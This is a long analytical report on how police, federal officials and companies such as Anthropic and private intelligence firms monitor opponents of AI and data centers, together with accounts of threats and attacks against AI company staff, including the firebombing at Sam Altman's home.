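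Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* explains why police have trouble with that question. Counterterrorism systems are designed to detect organizations, flows of money and declared loyalty to an ideology. A man who shoots at a councilor's house because of a zoning vote may have none of these. Without the usual signs, analysts are likely to focus on people who express anger online.

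Long before AI became controversial, fusion centers warned local police about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of the Keystone XL and Line 3 oil pipelines. The data center bulletin originated in Pennsylvania, where a similar scandal led Governor Ed Rendell to apologize in 2010. The state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

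In Atlanta, prosecutors brought domestic terrorism and racketeering charges against dozens of opponents of a police training center nicknamed "Cop City". One of those protesters sued, accusing Atlanta police of treating every critic as a would-be criminal and making arrests without cause, the AP reported. The conflict there had included a fatal shooting by state troopers. No prosecutor is known to have charged a data center opponent with terrorism over a protest.

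### NSPM-7 and the search for foreign influence

In September 2025, about ten weeks before the Philadelphia bulletin, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). It directs federal agencies to investigate the networks behind domestic terrorism and political violence, and lists anti-Americanism and anti-capitalism among the common threads in that violence. Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert* presents the police reports as following the memorandum.

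The memorandum probably encourages reports like the Philadelphia one, and it gives federal agents a reason to follow them up, but nobody has shown that it caused the Philadelphia report. The timing is consistent with a link, and the Philadelphia analysts singled out an "anti-capitalist" blog. However, the memorandum does not mention AI or data centers, and it gives orders to federal agencies, while the Philadelphia center belongs to a city police department. Fusion centers also wrote about pipeline protesters without any such memorandum.

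Some claim that China is behind the opposition to data centers. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on that opposition. His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American technology tycoon in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that, according to a homeland security official, the government was already scrutinizing Singham under NSPM-7, a presidential order on terrorism. The report relies on a single unnamed source for this, and Cotton complained that nobody in Singham's supposed network had been charged with failing to register as a foreign agent.

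In mid-September Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. Within days the Justice Department published a notice about people who further a foreign power's goals in public activities, including demonstrations. Klippenstein reads the two together as a declaration of war on AI's opponents. But the notice named no protest, and *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, from the law firm Wiley, treats it as a reminder of existing penalties after a quiet year for criminal enforcement. A resident who takes no foreign money and acts on nobody's instructions has little to fear from the foreign-agent laws, but may still hesitate to organize a rally after the president has called people like them traitors.

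Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups have lobbied for months for a "critical infrastructure" designation and for wider powers for AI companies and federal law enforcement to share information about US citizens. Such sharing need not amount to spying on dissenters, since a company that receives a bomb threat should be able to tell the FBI quickly. But private security firms also compile dossiers on protesters, and wider sharing could give police access to these.

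### Reading posts, labeling a movement, acting against a person

Police attention can mean that an analyst has read a campaigner's posts, included her movement in a terrorism bulletin, or sent an officer to her door. These affect her very differently, but much of the coverage treats them as the same.

Police can lawfully read public posts, and they do it constantly. Philadelphia police have openly discussed watching social media to prevent looting, illegal car meetups and shootings. Doing this over time is still surveillance, and it can deter people from speaking. Gripp would not say whether his department was still watching discussions of data centers. An analyst will very likely never notice a resident's post about her electricity bill, and one who does will most likely do nothing.

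Labeling does more damage, because an officer in another state who reads that "domestic violent extremists" oppose data centers may remember the phrase and forget that the issuing agency knew of no plan. When he is next on duty at a zoning meeting, he may see the attendees as possible suspects. This effect is plausible but hard to demonstrate, since officers are unlikely to write in an arrest report that a bulletin influenced them.

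Police have acted against some opponents. In February 2026, officers in Claremore, Oklahoma, arrested Darren Blanchard, a farmer who had spoken about 30 seconds past his time limit at a meeting about a data center. The city charged him with criminal trespass, which carries a $200 penalty, and 404 Media's *Bodycam Shows Moment Cops Arrested a Man for Speaking Too Long* reports that he vowed to fight the charge. Officials later asked for $17,000 to release body camera footage of the arrest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oklahoma City tries to charge farmer arrested at data center debate $17,000*.

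In Kansas, police dragged a teacher, Lux Claridge, out of a city meeting for clapping during a presentation and charged Claridge with interfering with officers. Gault (2026), in *Charges Dropped Against Person Who Clapped at a City Data Center Meeting*, reported the dismissal in August. Tom's Hardware's *Kansas town drops charges against teacher arrested for clapping during public hearings* notes that the dismissal was "without prejudice", so prosecutors could in theory bring the charge again.

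Blaze Media's *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes* (2026), an angry right-wing opinion piece, adds two more serious cases. In April Ismael Arvizu applauded a threat to start a recall petition against the supervisors of Imperial County, California. An officer led him out and arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with offenses that included threatening a public official. Around the time of the leaks, police in Dixon, Illinois, arrested Harley Delander, who had organized a protest outside the home of a former state legislator promoting a data center site. He faces felony charges of intimidation and stalking. Blaze Media calls this the criminalization of sharp debate, and it may be right about Arvizu. The Dixon case is harder to judge, because a crowd outside a politician's house would frighten many families a few weeks after somebody shot at Gibson's, and because whether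 Delander committed a crime depends on messages that a court has yet to weigh.

These arrests all resulted from what someone did in a meeting room or outside a house, and no public evidence connects any of them with a fusion center. Blaze Media suggests that officials invent a vague threat to justify arrests. A simpler explanation is that small-town officials are facing the largest and angriest crowds of their careers, and some call the police too quickly. The remedy would be better rules for public meetings, which would not affect intelligence bulletins.

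Opponents can also face legal action without police involvement. Stern (2026), in *An Arkansas Mom Obtained Public Records About a New Data Center*, describes a woman who was sued after she obtained records about a Google project. Stern wants a federal law against lawsuits meant to deter speech.

### The stop in Birmingham, Alabama

The most serious claim of police retaliation comes from Madelyn Greene, the president of the Oxmoor neighborhood association in Birmingham. On May 13, 2026, she and another resident sued the city and Nebius, a Dutch company building a 300-megawatt data center nearby. Four days later, two police officers stopped her car while she was on her way home from church.

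BirminghamWatch's *Oxmoor Leader Alleges Police Harassment After Data Center Lawsuit* (2026) summarizes a letter about the stop from Greene's lawyer, Mark Parnell, to the city attorney. According to the letter, Greene was driving the route she had taken for 22 years, through a business park that is now the construction site. The officers identified no traffic offense and told her they had stopped her because of complaints in the area about harassment of police. When she tried to film them, they left without giving their names or badge numbers. They issued no ticket or warning. Parnell called the stop "pretextual harassment" meant to intimidate her.

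The police department's press office was not available for comment. City spokesperson Rick Journey said the city could not discuss the matter because of the pending case. The public therefore has only one side's account, from a lawyer who is suing the city. On May 25 the plaintiffs also accused the city and Nebius of a civil conspiracy, according to BirminghamWatch's *New Legal Filing Suggests Birmingham Helped Developers Evade Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

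If Greene's account is accurate, the stop was probably unlawful whatever the motive, because officers need a specific reason to suspect a driver. The explanation she says they gave is odd, and so is their departure when she began to film. The stop was retaliation only if the officers knew who she was and stopped her because of the lawsuit. The timing suggests this, but Journey said two days after the stop that the city had not yet formally received the lawsuit. That makes it less likely that the city had organized a response by that Sunday, though the officers could still have heard about the lawsuit from the news or from colleagues. Police may instead have been watching the construction site and stopping cars that passed through it.

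This claim is easy to check, unlike most of its kind. Parnell asked the city to preserve radio traffic, body camera footage and internal reports, and to identify the two officers. A recording of officers running her license plate and recognizing her name would strongly support his case, while a recording of a dispatcher sending them to look for a similar car would almost disprove it. For now the allegation is credible but unproven, and nothing links the stop to a bulletin or to NSPM-7.

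### What a better bulletin would contain

Police can't ignore someone firing 13 bullets into a councilor's house. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* proposes that concern should begin when opposition to a policy turns into hostility toward specific people, companies or buildings. This threshold is narrower than the Philadelphia analysts' approach, but it would still cover a lot of ordinary political activity, because nearly every residents' group names a specific company and building, and many see the company as an enemy.

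The Counter Extremism Project has a better test, which is to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement toward action. Under that test, the Philadelphia analysts would have kept the comments about the Amazon site near Berwick and said whether anyone had looked into them. They might have kept the image board thread about explosives, with advice for the roughly 16 existing data centers in the area on protecting their power supply. They would have cut the *Dune* post, the boycotts and the electricity bills, leaving perhaps one page of mostly useful material.

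Such a bulletin would also put the threats in proportion. The Counter Extremism Project notes that the Soufan Center, a security research group, found hundreds of threatening posts but judged them a small fraction of the wider discussion. The Soufan Center (2026) adds that many organizations critical of AI have distanced themselves from violence. An officer policing a zoning meeting needs to know both facts. Because the shooter in Indianapolis targeted a politician's home, a good bulletin would include advice for local officials on reporting threats and securing their homes, which requires no information about protesters.

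A narrow bulletin would miss an attacker who never posts anything specific, but a broad one would probably miss him too, because he would look like the millions of other people who dislike data centers. Broad monitoring may also make matters worse. The West Point article warns that governments that treat lawful opposition as a security threat can convince people that peaceful protest is useless and push some of them toward violence.

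Police still need to know when 500 people plan to march past a construction site, if only to close the road. They can record the date, route and expected numbers in an ordinary event notice without using the word "extremist", and delete the notice after the march.

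## Companies that monitor protesters: Anthropic's security team and private intelligence firms

The First Amendment restrains governments, so a company can read protesters' public posts and keep notes on them under fewer legal limits than a police department. In September 2026 The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Anthropic does watch for protests, and it keeps files on people it thinks may turn violent. However, there is no public evidence that it has investigated a peaceful campaigner, or that any company has infiltrated or hacked a group campaigning against AI.

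### From an angry post to a police report

Companies use the term "protective intelligence" for the security work of finding people who may harm their staff or buildings. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Protective Intelligence Specialist*, a job paying $170,000 to $220,000 a year, describes most of this work.

The specialist first monitors social media, the dark web (sites that ordinary browsers and search engines can't reach) and other sources of open-source intelligence, which is information gathered from public material. This usually means running automated searches for executives' names, office addresses and violent words, then discarding irrelevant results such as sarcasm and song lyrics.

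If a post still looks worrying, the specialist opens a file on its author as a "person of interest" and tries to find out who they are and whether they could carry out the threat. In June 2026 a man in Oklahoma who wanted a refund wrote in a customer support chat that he would come to Anthropic's office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check and found that the man had a criminal history involving violence, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarizes The San Francisco Standard's review of police records. The employee told police he believed the threat was credible, but noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma.

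The specialist also has to judge whether someone is moving closer to violence. Anthropic asks applicants for experience with the WAVR-21, a 21-item guide to assessing the risk of workplace violence that covers weapons, planning and stalking, among other things. A single message reveals little, so analysts look for changes, such as from insults to threats, or from threats to a photograph of the office door. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to catch such patterns early. A file is therefore not much use unless it stays open for a while, and Anthropic doesn't mention in its job advertisements when files are closed.

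The last stage is a referral to police. Anthropic expects the specialist to build relationships with law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The Journal found that the company's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported. So some people in the files do go on to cause alarm, but most probably never will.

Attackers are so rare that even an excellent analyst would mostly flag harmless people. If 10,000 people posted furious messages about Anthropic in a year, and five of them would ever attack anyone, an analyst who spotted four of the five and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would open files on 104 people, 100 of them harmless. That is tolerable if guards only learn their faces, but much worse if police visit them all.

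### The American Prospect's evidence against Anthropic

Boguslaw, who wrote the magazine's investigation, relied mainly on job advertisements, a podcast interview with Anthropic security managers, and other outlets' reporting on threats. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

One of the advertisements, from August 2026, offered $180,000 to $230,000 a year for an intelligence specialist to track and investigate global threats, including terrorism, crime, states' targeting of the AI sector, and activism. Anthropic's advertisement for a more senior post, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, lists almost the same threats, plus insider risk, and offers up to $275,000.

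The list seems to cover anything that might close an office or strand a traveling employee. It includes geopolitical instability, which, like a march, is not a crime. Campaigners still have reason to dislike being listed beside terrorists, but a security manager who ignored activism would be doing the job badly, because Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of an AI company.

Other phrases in the advertisements should worry campaigners more. The August specialist would do "deep-dive research" on specific "actors", which could mean someone who posts about rifles or someone who organizes rallies. Anthropic tells applicants for the protective intelligence job that its security team protects the company's "reputation" as well as its people. The senior recruit would build "trusted relationships" with the legal department, through which notes on a protest organizer could reach the company's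 lawyers. Nobody has shown that this has happened at Anthropic.

The podcast provides the only concrete example of Anthropic monitoring a protest. Keon Ellison, who manages its security operations center, described an executive's trip to a major city, which probably took place in 2024. Samdesk, a contractor that detects risks in real time, had alerted the team to a planned protest. It then gave about an hour's notice that the organizers had changed the start time because of a permit problem. Ellison said that without the warning the executives would have left their meetings and run into "the heart of the disruption". The team planned another route and brought the executive in through a hotel's service entrance.

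Boguslaw presents this as monitoring of activists, but in the passage he quotes, Ellison doesn't say what the protest was about. It may have had nothing to do with AI, in which case the team was doing little more than checking for local disruptions. Even if the protesters were targeting Anthropic, Ellison described learning only when and where they would gather, not who they were.

On the same podcast, Anthropic's security program manager said the goal would be to move from reacting to "proactive and predictive" work. Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, a term from Philip K. Dick's fiction, in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The comparison doesn't fit the known cases well, because Anthropic reported people who had apparently threatened to shoot or bomb its staff, and such a threat can itself be a crime.

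Other outlets repeated the story less carefully. The headline of Krištopaitytė (2026), *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, gave the broadest version. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* linked the advertised job to a "pre-crime" approach, although the phrase is Boguslaw's, not Anthropic's.

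Anthropic's fullest public explanation of its security work is in its stock market listing documents, where it wrote that "we have experienced threats to employee safety". Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against Anthropic and OpenAI employees. Anthropic also described its protection of senior executives as comparable to that at other well-known technology companies, according to Lin (2026) in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*. The three advertised intelligence jobs would together cost at most $725,000 a year in salaries, about a quarter of what the company spent protecting Amodei, its chief executive. These jobs may be only part of a larger team, but they are weak evidence of an "extensive" system.

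Boguslaw cites no comparable advertisements from OpenAI or Google, so his investigation can't show that Anthropic monitors activists more closely than its rivals do. OpenAI locked down its offices in November 2025 because it feared an attack by one activist, which suggests that its security staff also monitor activists or get information from someone who does.

Boguslaw also sees a contradiction with Anthropic's refusal, earlier in 2026, to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. That seems strained, since finding out about a protest near a hotel is much narrower than spying on a whole population. But Anthropic has information that most corporate security teams lack, namely what customers type to its chatbot, Claude.

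### Threats made in conversations with Claude

In August 2026 a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic banned his account and reported him to San Francisco police, who did not arrest him. He later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking and was embarrassed.

Anthropic gave police his name but refused to show them his messages, citing internal policy. This protected some of his privacy, but officers had to rely on the company's summary. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic told police he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". The messages quoted in the press are about one person. He may have written more, but officers could not check without the transcript. A company that gives police someone's name should at least give them that person's exact words.

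The case was one of at least nine in which Anthropic reported threats to San Francisco police in 2026. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or the support service. In all five, the company gave police identifying details such as email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses. It did so even when its security staff doubted the threat, Focal News reports.

On July 29, for example, a user told Claude that they were taking 20 pounds of plastic explosive to Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon, and demanded that Claude call 911. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and an emergency number. Anthropic filed its report the next day, too late to have prevented a bombing that afternoon. The analyst who spoke to police did not find the threat credible, partly because nothing had happened.

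Anthropic does not always refuse to share messages. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* describes a man in South Korea who threatened the company's headquarters in a chat. Anthropic gave the FBI his messages and data, and the police who visited him found nothing dangerous. The company also reports threats against others. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida woman whom deputies arrested after Anthropic reported her for allegedly threatening to "shoot up" a sheriff's office.

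The best argument for reporting early comes from OpenAI's experience. Some of its staff wanted to alert police about a ChatGPT user, but company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm and only banned the account. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Mother Jones, 2026). Local police already knew of other worrying behavior, so a report might not have prevented the killings, but few security managers would now want to explain why they hadn't gone to the police.

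Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that AI companies face serious liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. He also expects them to report more people who don't deserve it as public hostility grows. Both points seem right. A mistaken report does the company very little harm, even though it may bring armed police to the customer's door.

None of the San Francisco cases described in detail involves a known member of a campaign group. The user who mentioned explosives complained to the Standard that AI harms neurodivergent people, a grievance many campaigners would recognize, but Anthropic reported the user for a bomb threat rather than for that opinion. A campaigner who jokes to Claude about shooting executives has reason to expect a police report, but there is no known reason to expect one for using Claude to write a hostile leaflet.

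### Firms that sell warnings about protest

Companies can also buy intelligence about their opponents. In March 2025 RANE Network, a corporate intelligence firm, offered a report on rising "anti-technology sector sentiment" to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate transmission of electricity, gas and oil. The report would have covered the causes of this hostility, the role of conspiracy theories, and the dangers to supply chains. Boguslaw, who obtained the offer, does not report that the commission bought anything.

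He describes such products as dossiers about critics, which suggests files on named people. RANE's proposed topics are all broad trends, however, and a think tank could have written much of the report. RANE went further in a May 2026 webinar, where its analysts discussed protests by artists, labor unions and laid-off workers, recommended watching "online chatter", and warned that some anti-technology and environmental groups had turned to violent extremism in the past. That is true of some groups, but clients who hear it in the same webinar as a description of striking workers may wrongly come to fear the workers.

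RANE also owns Stratfor, an intelligence company it acquired in 2020. In 2011 hackers from Anonymous broke into Stratfor, and WikiLeaks published millions of its emails, some of which described monitoring critics of Dow Chemical and Coca-Cola. A private firm that keeps files on people may therefore expose them by sharing the information or by failing to secure it.

In June 2026 Kroll, which Boguslaw calls the world's largest corporate investigation firm, advertised "risk intelligence" to data center operators on activism, labor tensions, public controversy and "reputational events". The service openly covers threats to a client's business, such as a controversy that could lose it a building permit, as well as threats to its staff. *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) reports that Data Center Watch, which counts local opposition groups, similarly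 advertised for researchers to search social media and other sources for "political risks" to projects.

Liferaft, a subsidiary of the security company Securitas, has published the most detailed example of this work. Its report of July 31, 2026, drew on thousands of social media and forum posts that expressed anger at AI executives, opposition to new data centers or resentment of the resources those centers use. Liferaft warned of a shift from "personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric", and said that this "tracks with how movements organize". That description is accurate, but it also fits every successful petition, so a client who treats the shift as a warning sign will grow more worried as its opponents become better at ordinary politics. The Philadelphia police analysts' list of warning signs has the same problem.

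Liferaft also says that digital threats against AI executives and data centers rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. Lin does not give the number of threats, and a rise from 10 to 70 would mean something very different from a rise from 1,000 to 7,000. The period also includes the April attack on Sam Altman's home, which probably set off a burst of violent talk online. Threats very likely did increase that spring, but the sevenfold figure is a poor basis for a security budget.

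Firms like these have a financial reason to find threats. A client may stop paying if the firm keeps reporting no threats, and may buy a larger package after reading about a surge. If the firm warns of an attack that never comes, the client may credit the extra guards, but if it misses a real one, it will probably lose the contract. So even an honest analyst will tend to include doubtful cases. The main check is an experienced customer, because a security director who receives 50 false alarms a week will eventually look for another supplier. A utility regulator or a small developer with no security department is less able to recognize false alarms.

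### The claim that China pays data center opponents

Some investors and officials believe opposition to data centers is partly a foreign operation. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that some of it is "foreign-sourced dark money", and the fund manager Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report, found that the idea had spread quickly among wealthy technology investors despite a lack of evidence. Many of the people promoting it have invested in AI.

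Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind the Utah project, made the most specific accusation. He said on Fox News that "my guys" had done a "deep dig into the IP addresses" and found two "cells" working for the Chinese government. He identified the cells as the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the political consultancy Elevate Strategies, and named several current and former employees of both.

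An IP address can show roughly where a device connected to the internet, but not who pays its owner. O'Leary did not respond to NPR's questions about the claims, which both organizations deny. The nonprofit's communications director said O'Leary alleged that it had received millions of dollars from the Communist Party, but its tax filings show revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. Gabi Finlayson of Elevate Strategies said the firm had posted about the project but played no central part in opposing it.

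If O'Leary described the search accurately, this is a clearer case of a developer investigating named opponents than anything The American Prospect found at Anthropic. The accusation could also have frightened those opponents, although the Alliance's staff say they laughed and then made a fundraising video featuring a hammer and sickle.

China has tried to influence the debate. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers in the winter of 2025–26. A private Chinese technology firm with provincial government clients probably ran the accounts. The operators posed as Americans and complained about energy demand and electricity prices, but few people paid attention. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded. OpenAI needs data centers and would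 benefit if the public blamed China for the opposition to them, so its finding that the campaign had little effect is more credible than O'Leary's claim.

OpenAI reported no evidence that the operators paid any American campaigner. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which lobbies for cryptocurrency, alleged a wider campaign involving Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and left-wing groups, but offered little direct evidence. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said "we haven't found much". He could not rule out secret payments, but said China has little need to make them because so many Americans already oppose data centers for their own reasons.

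### Infiltration and hacking

There is no documented case of a company hacking people who campaign against AI development or placing an undercover agent in one of their groups. But companies in other industries have been accused of hiring hackers to target critics, so the possibility is real, and a competent infiltrator would leave little evidence.

The closest thing to a precedent comes from a data center investment conference in Chicago in September 2025. Kevin Nichols, who works for the environmental group Earth Charter Indiana, says a speaker there compared promoting data centers to the counterinsurgency tactics the speaker had used in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Nichols, these included "going undercover in bars and churches" to judge whether a community would resist a project. Jackson and Totoni do not name the speaker, and the account relies on one opponent's memory. Even if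 it is accurate, a consultant who gauges local opinion by listening to strangers in a bar is being sneaky, but much less deceptive than one who joins a residents' group under a false name.

A case in New Mexico is better supported. Daisy Maldonado, a candidate for the Doña Ana County Commission, says that a man who first introduced himself as a community organizer turned out to work for BorderPlex Digital Assets, one of the companies behind a data center planned for OpenAI and Oracle. She says he recruited people to speak in favor of the project. Others report that he spoke at county commission meetings without mentioning his employer. BorderPlex did not respond to a request for comment. If the accounts are right, he misled residents about whose side he was on. But his aim was apparently to win support for the project, and nobody has accused him of reporting on opponents.

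## Attacks and threats against AI company employees

AI companies say they watch protesters to keep their staff safe, and since late 2025 they have had good reason to worry. Prosecutors accuse one man of trying to kill OpenAI's chief executive, and San Francisco police have responded to several threats against people at OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the reported incidents injured an employee.

The incidents range in seriousness from physical attacks on people or buildings, through specific threats, to angry speech. Someone who makes a specific threat says who will be harmed, and often how. Angry speech covers insults and ill wishes from people who don't say they will do anything, and American law protects most of it. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Counterman v. Colorado*, prosecutors who charge someone over a threat have had to show at least that the speaker knew others might well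 take the words as a threat of violence, and went ahead anyway. News stories often call all three "threats", which makes it hard to tell how much danger anyone is in.

### The lockdown at OpenAI

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. WIRED reported that an internal message named a man from Stop AI who had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had visited the company's buildings before. The company advised staff to take off their badges when they left and avoid clothes with its logo. Late that morning, someone had called 911 about a man making threats near the Mission Bay offices, and someone said on the police radio that he might have bought weapons.

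The man was Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's two founders. In a statement after the lockdown, the group said that he had assaulted another member earlier that week for refusing him access to the group's money. He had also renounced nonviolence, and that member feared he might get a weapon and use it on people at AI companies. Stop AI expelled him and warned the police. On Friday morning its members found his West Oakland home unlocked and Kirchner gone.

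The group also said that it had not believed he owned a weapon and that it knew of no specific threat, which its members later repeated to Morgan. Its statement and the police radio message may have had the same origin. One person's fear that Kirchner might get a gun could have become, after a phone call or two, a report that he might have bought guns. None of the reports at the time established that he had bought a weapon, set out for OpenAI's offices or threatened a particular employee. He may have been dangerous, but nobody has shown that he attempted anything.

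OpenAI was still right to lock the doors. Its security staff knew that a man who had been to the building had just assaulted a colleague of his, given up on nonviolence and disappeared, and keeping people indoors for an afternoon was a minor inconvenience. Stop AI, the most radical of the campaign groups, also acted responsibly by reporting its own founder to the police, which many organizations fail to do when one of their leaders becomes dangerous.

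### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

Less than five months later, someone did attack. Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from prosecutors' allegations, which they have to prove in court.

Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, checked into a hotel in San Francisco on April 6, 2026. He spent the night of April 8 in Redding, in the far north of California, and returned to the hotel the next day, according to police records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle and summarized in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The authorities have not explained the trip.

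Prosecutors say he threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in Russian Hill at about 3:30 a.m. on April 10. It set fire to the top of the driveway gate. He ran off and less than an hour later was at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). There he allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and told security guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

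Police arrested Moreno-Gama with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document. In the first part of the document, which carried his name and the title "Your Last Warning", he called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses for several of them. He wrote that he had tried to kill Altman, and invited others to join his movement. The document ended with a letter to Altman that began "If by some miracle you live". He had also emailed a version to his former college in Texas that day, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

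He faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm, so the second charge probably refers to the bottle. California has separately charged him with eight offenses, including two counts of attempted murder, trying to set fire to the house and having a firebomb. OPB put the possible state sentence at 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5.

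### Attempted murder or "a property crime"?

His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters in April that the case was "a property crime at best" because nobody was hurt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). But attempted murder requires an intent to kill and a direct step toward doing it, so a clumsy attack that injures nobody can still qualify.

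The document is the best evidence of Moreno-Gama's intent. If he wrote it, he expected Altman to die and prepared a confession in advance. Heather Trevisan, an assistant district attorney, told a bail hearing in May that he had planned for weeks, rented a car, obtained a gun and ammunition, and driven from Texas. She said he meant to kill the people in the house or "to flush them out and kill them when they left".

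The second half of that theory, that Moreno-Gama meant to shoot people as they fled, has a weakness. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a hotel room registered to him. If it was the gun he had brought from Texas, he left it behind that night, and the U.S. Attorney's Office didn't list a gun among the things police found on him. He might have planned to use the knife that prosecutors say he also brought, or he might not have planned that far ahead. None of this helps him much if the jury believes he threw the bottle to burn the house with people asleep in it.

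Ward's main argument is about his mental state. She described him as a community college student who worked at a pizzeria, had no criminal record, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. By July she was saying he had been in acute psychosis at the time. California allows a defendant to use evidence of mental illness to argue that he never formed the intent to kill. Weeks of planning make that harder to believe but don't rule it out, because people with psychotic beliefs can make detailed plans based on them. Trevisan complained that the defense had blacked out most of the doctor's report it handed over, so prosecutors had not been able to test the claim.

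Judge Kenneth Wine kept Moreno-Gama in jail. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* quotes Wine as calling it "extraordinary" to throw a firebomb at a house, even incompetently. Ruling only on bail, Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public. The defense asked whether the court would treat the case the same way if the victim were not a billionaire. The court probably would, since few judges would release anyone accused of firebombing an occupied house at night.

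In July the court heard that his diagnosis made him eligible for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Ward said the defense was not pursuing it for now. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) gives August 19 as the date of his preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. He had asked for more time before the hearing. At that point he still faced both prosecutions and had not been convicted in either.

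### A possible helper, and a second incident

Police have considered whether Moreno-Gama had help. On April 8 a young woman phoned his hotel to request a late checkout for him, and in June investigators were still trying to identify her. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because a friend or relative who knew nothing about a firebomb could easily have made it, but police have good reason to question her. If she did help him, the case would be more alarming, because at least two people would have agreed on a killing.

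Two days after the firebombing, San Francisco police arrested two people over a suspected gunshot near Altman's house. According to press reports at the time, police booked the pair for negligent discharge of a firearm, which doesn't require shooting at anyone, though some early stories called the incident a second attack on Altman. Moreno-Gama was already in custody, and no public evidence connects the shot with him or with anyone's views on AI. Without such evidence, it shouldn't be counted as an attack on AI company employees.

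### Threats to ordinary staff

On April 15, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man got into Anthropic's lobby by following close behind an employee who had just swiped a badge. He showed a security guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it and said he had come to warn somebody that this executive was "going to be killed". Ellis and colleagues reported the incident in The Wall Street Journal in July, based on records they had seen. They say it ended without violence or an arrest.

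The man's words could be a threat, a sincere warning or a symptom of illness, and the guard had to respond before anyone could tell which. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), an Italian news site's summary of the Journal's article, calls the episode an act of intimidation, which assumes he meant a threat. Intruders can get past even expensive badge readers at Anthropic because most people find it rude to shut a door on whoever is behind them, and this man could as easily have been carrying a gun as an envelope.

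Also in April, a man who had used a false name when he sought work at Anthropic allegedly posted a threat to skin its employees' children as "punishment" for a theft he blamed on the company. The threat specified a method but no particular family, so every parent on the staff had some reason to be afraid. A hostile applicant may also learn the names of employees a stranger would not know, since recruiters and interviewers introduce themselves.

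Known incidents from August to early December 2026 involved words rather than physical attacks. The Anthropic employee who spoke to police about the August message mentioning an AR-15 said he was not worried for his safety but wanted a record of the message, according to Focal News. The man in South Korea made his threat in November, "apparently in jest", after getting frustrated with Claude's answers, according to AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

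His frustration suggests that some of these threats come from unhappy customers, of the kind that airlines and insurance companies also deal with. The Oklahoma man with the pistol was another. He had spent more than $1,000 on credits to build an app, and was angry about glitches as well as the refund. He later said the company "did what it was supposed to do" by reporting him, and he still uses Claude. The user who wrote about plastic explosive had a grievance against AI itself, but Anthropic's offices were closed that week.

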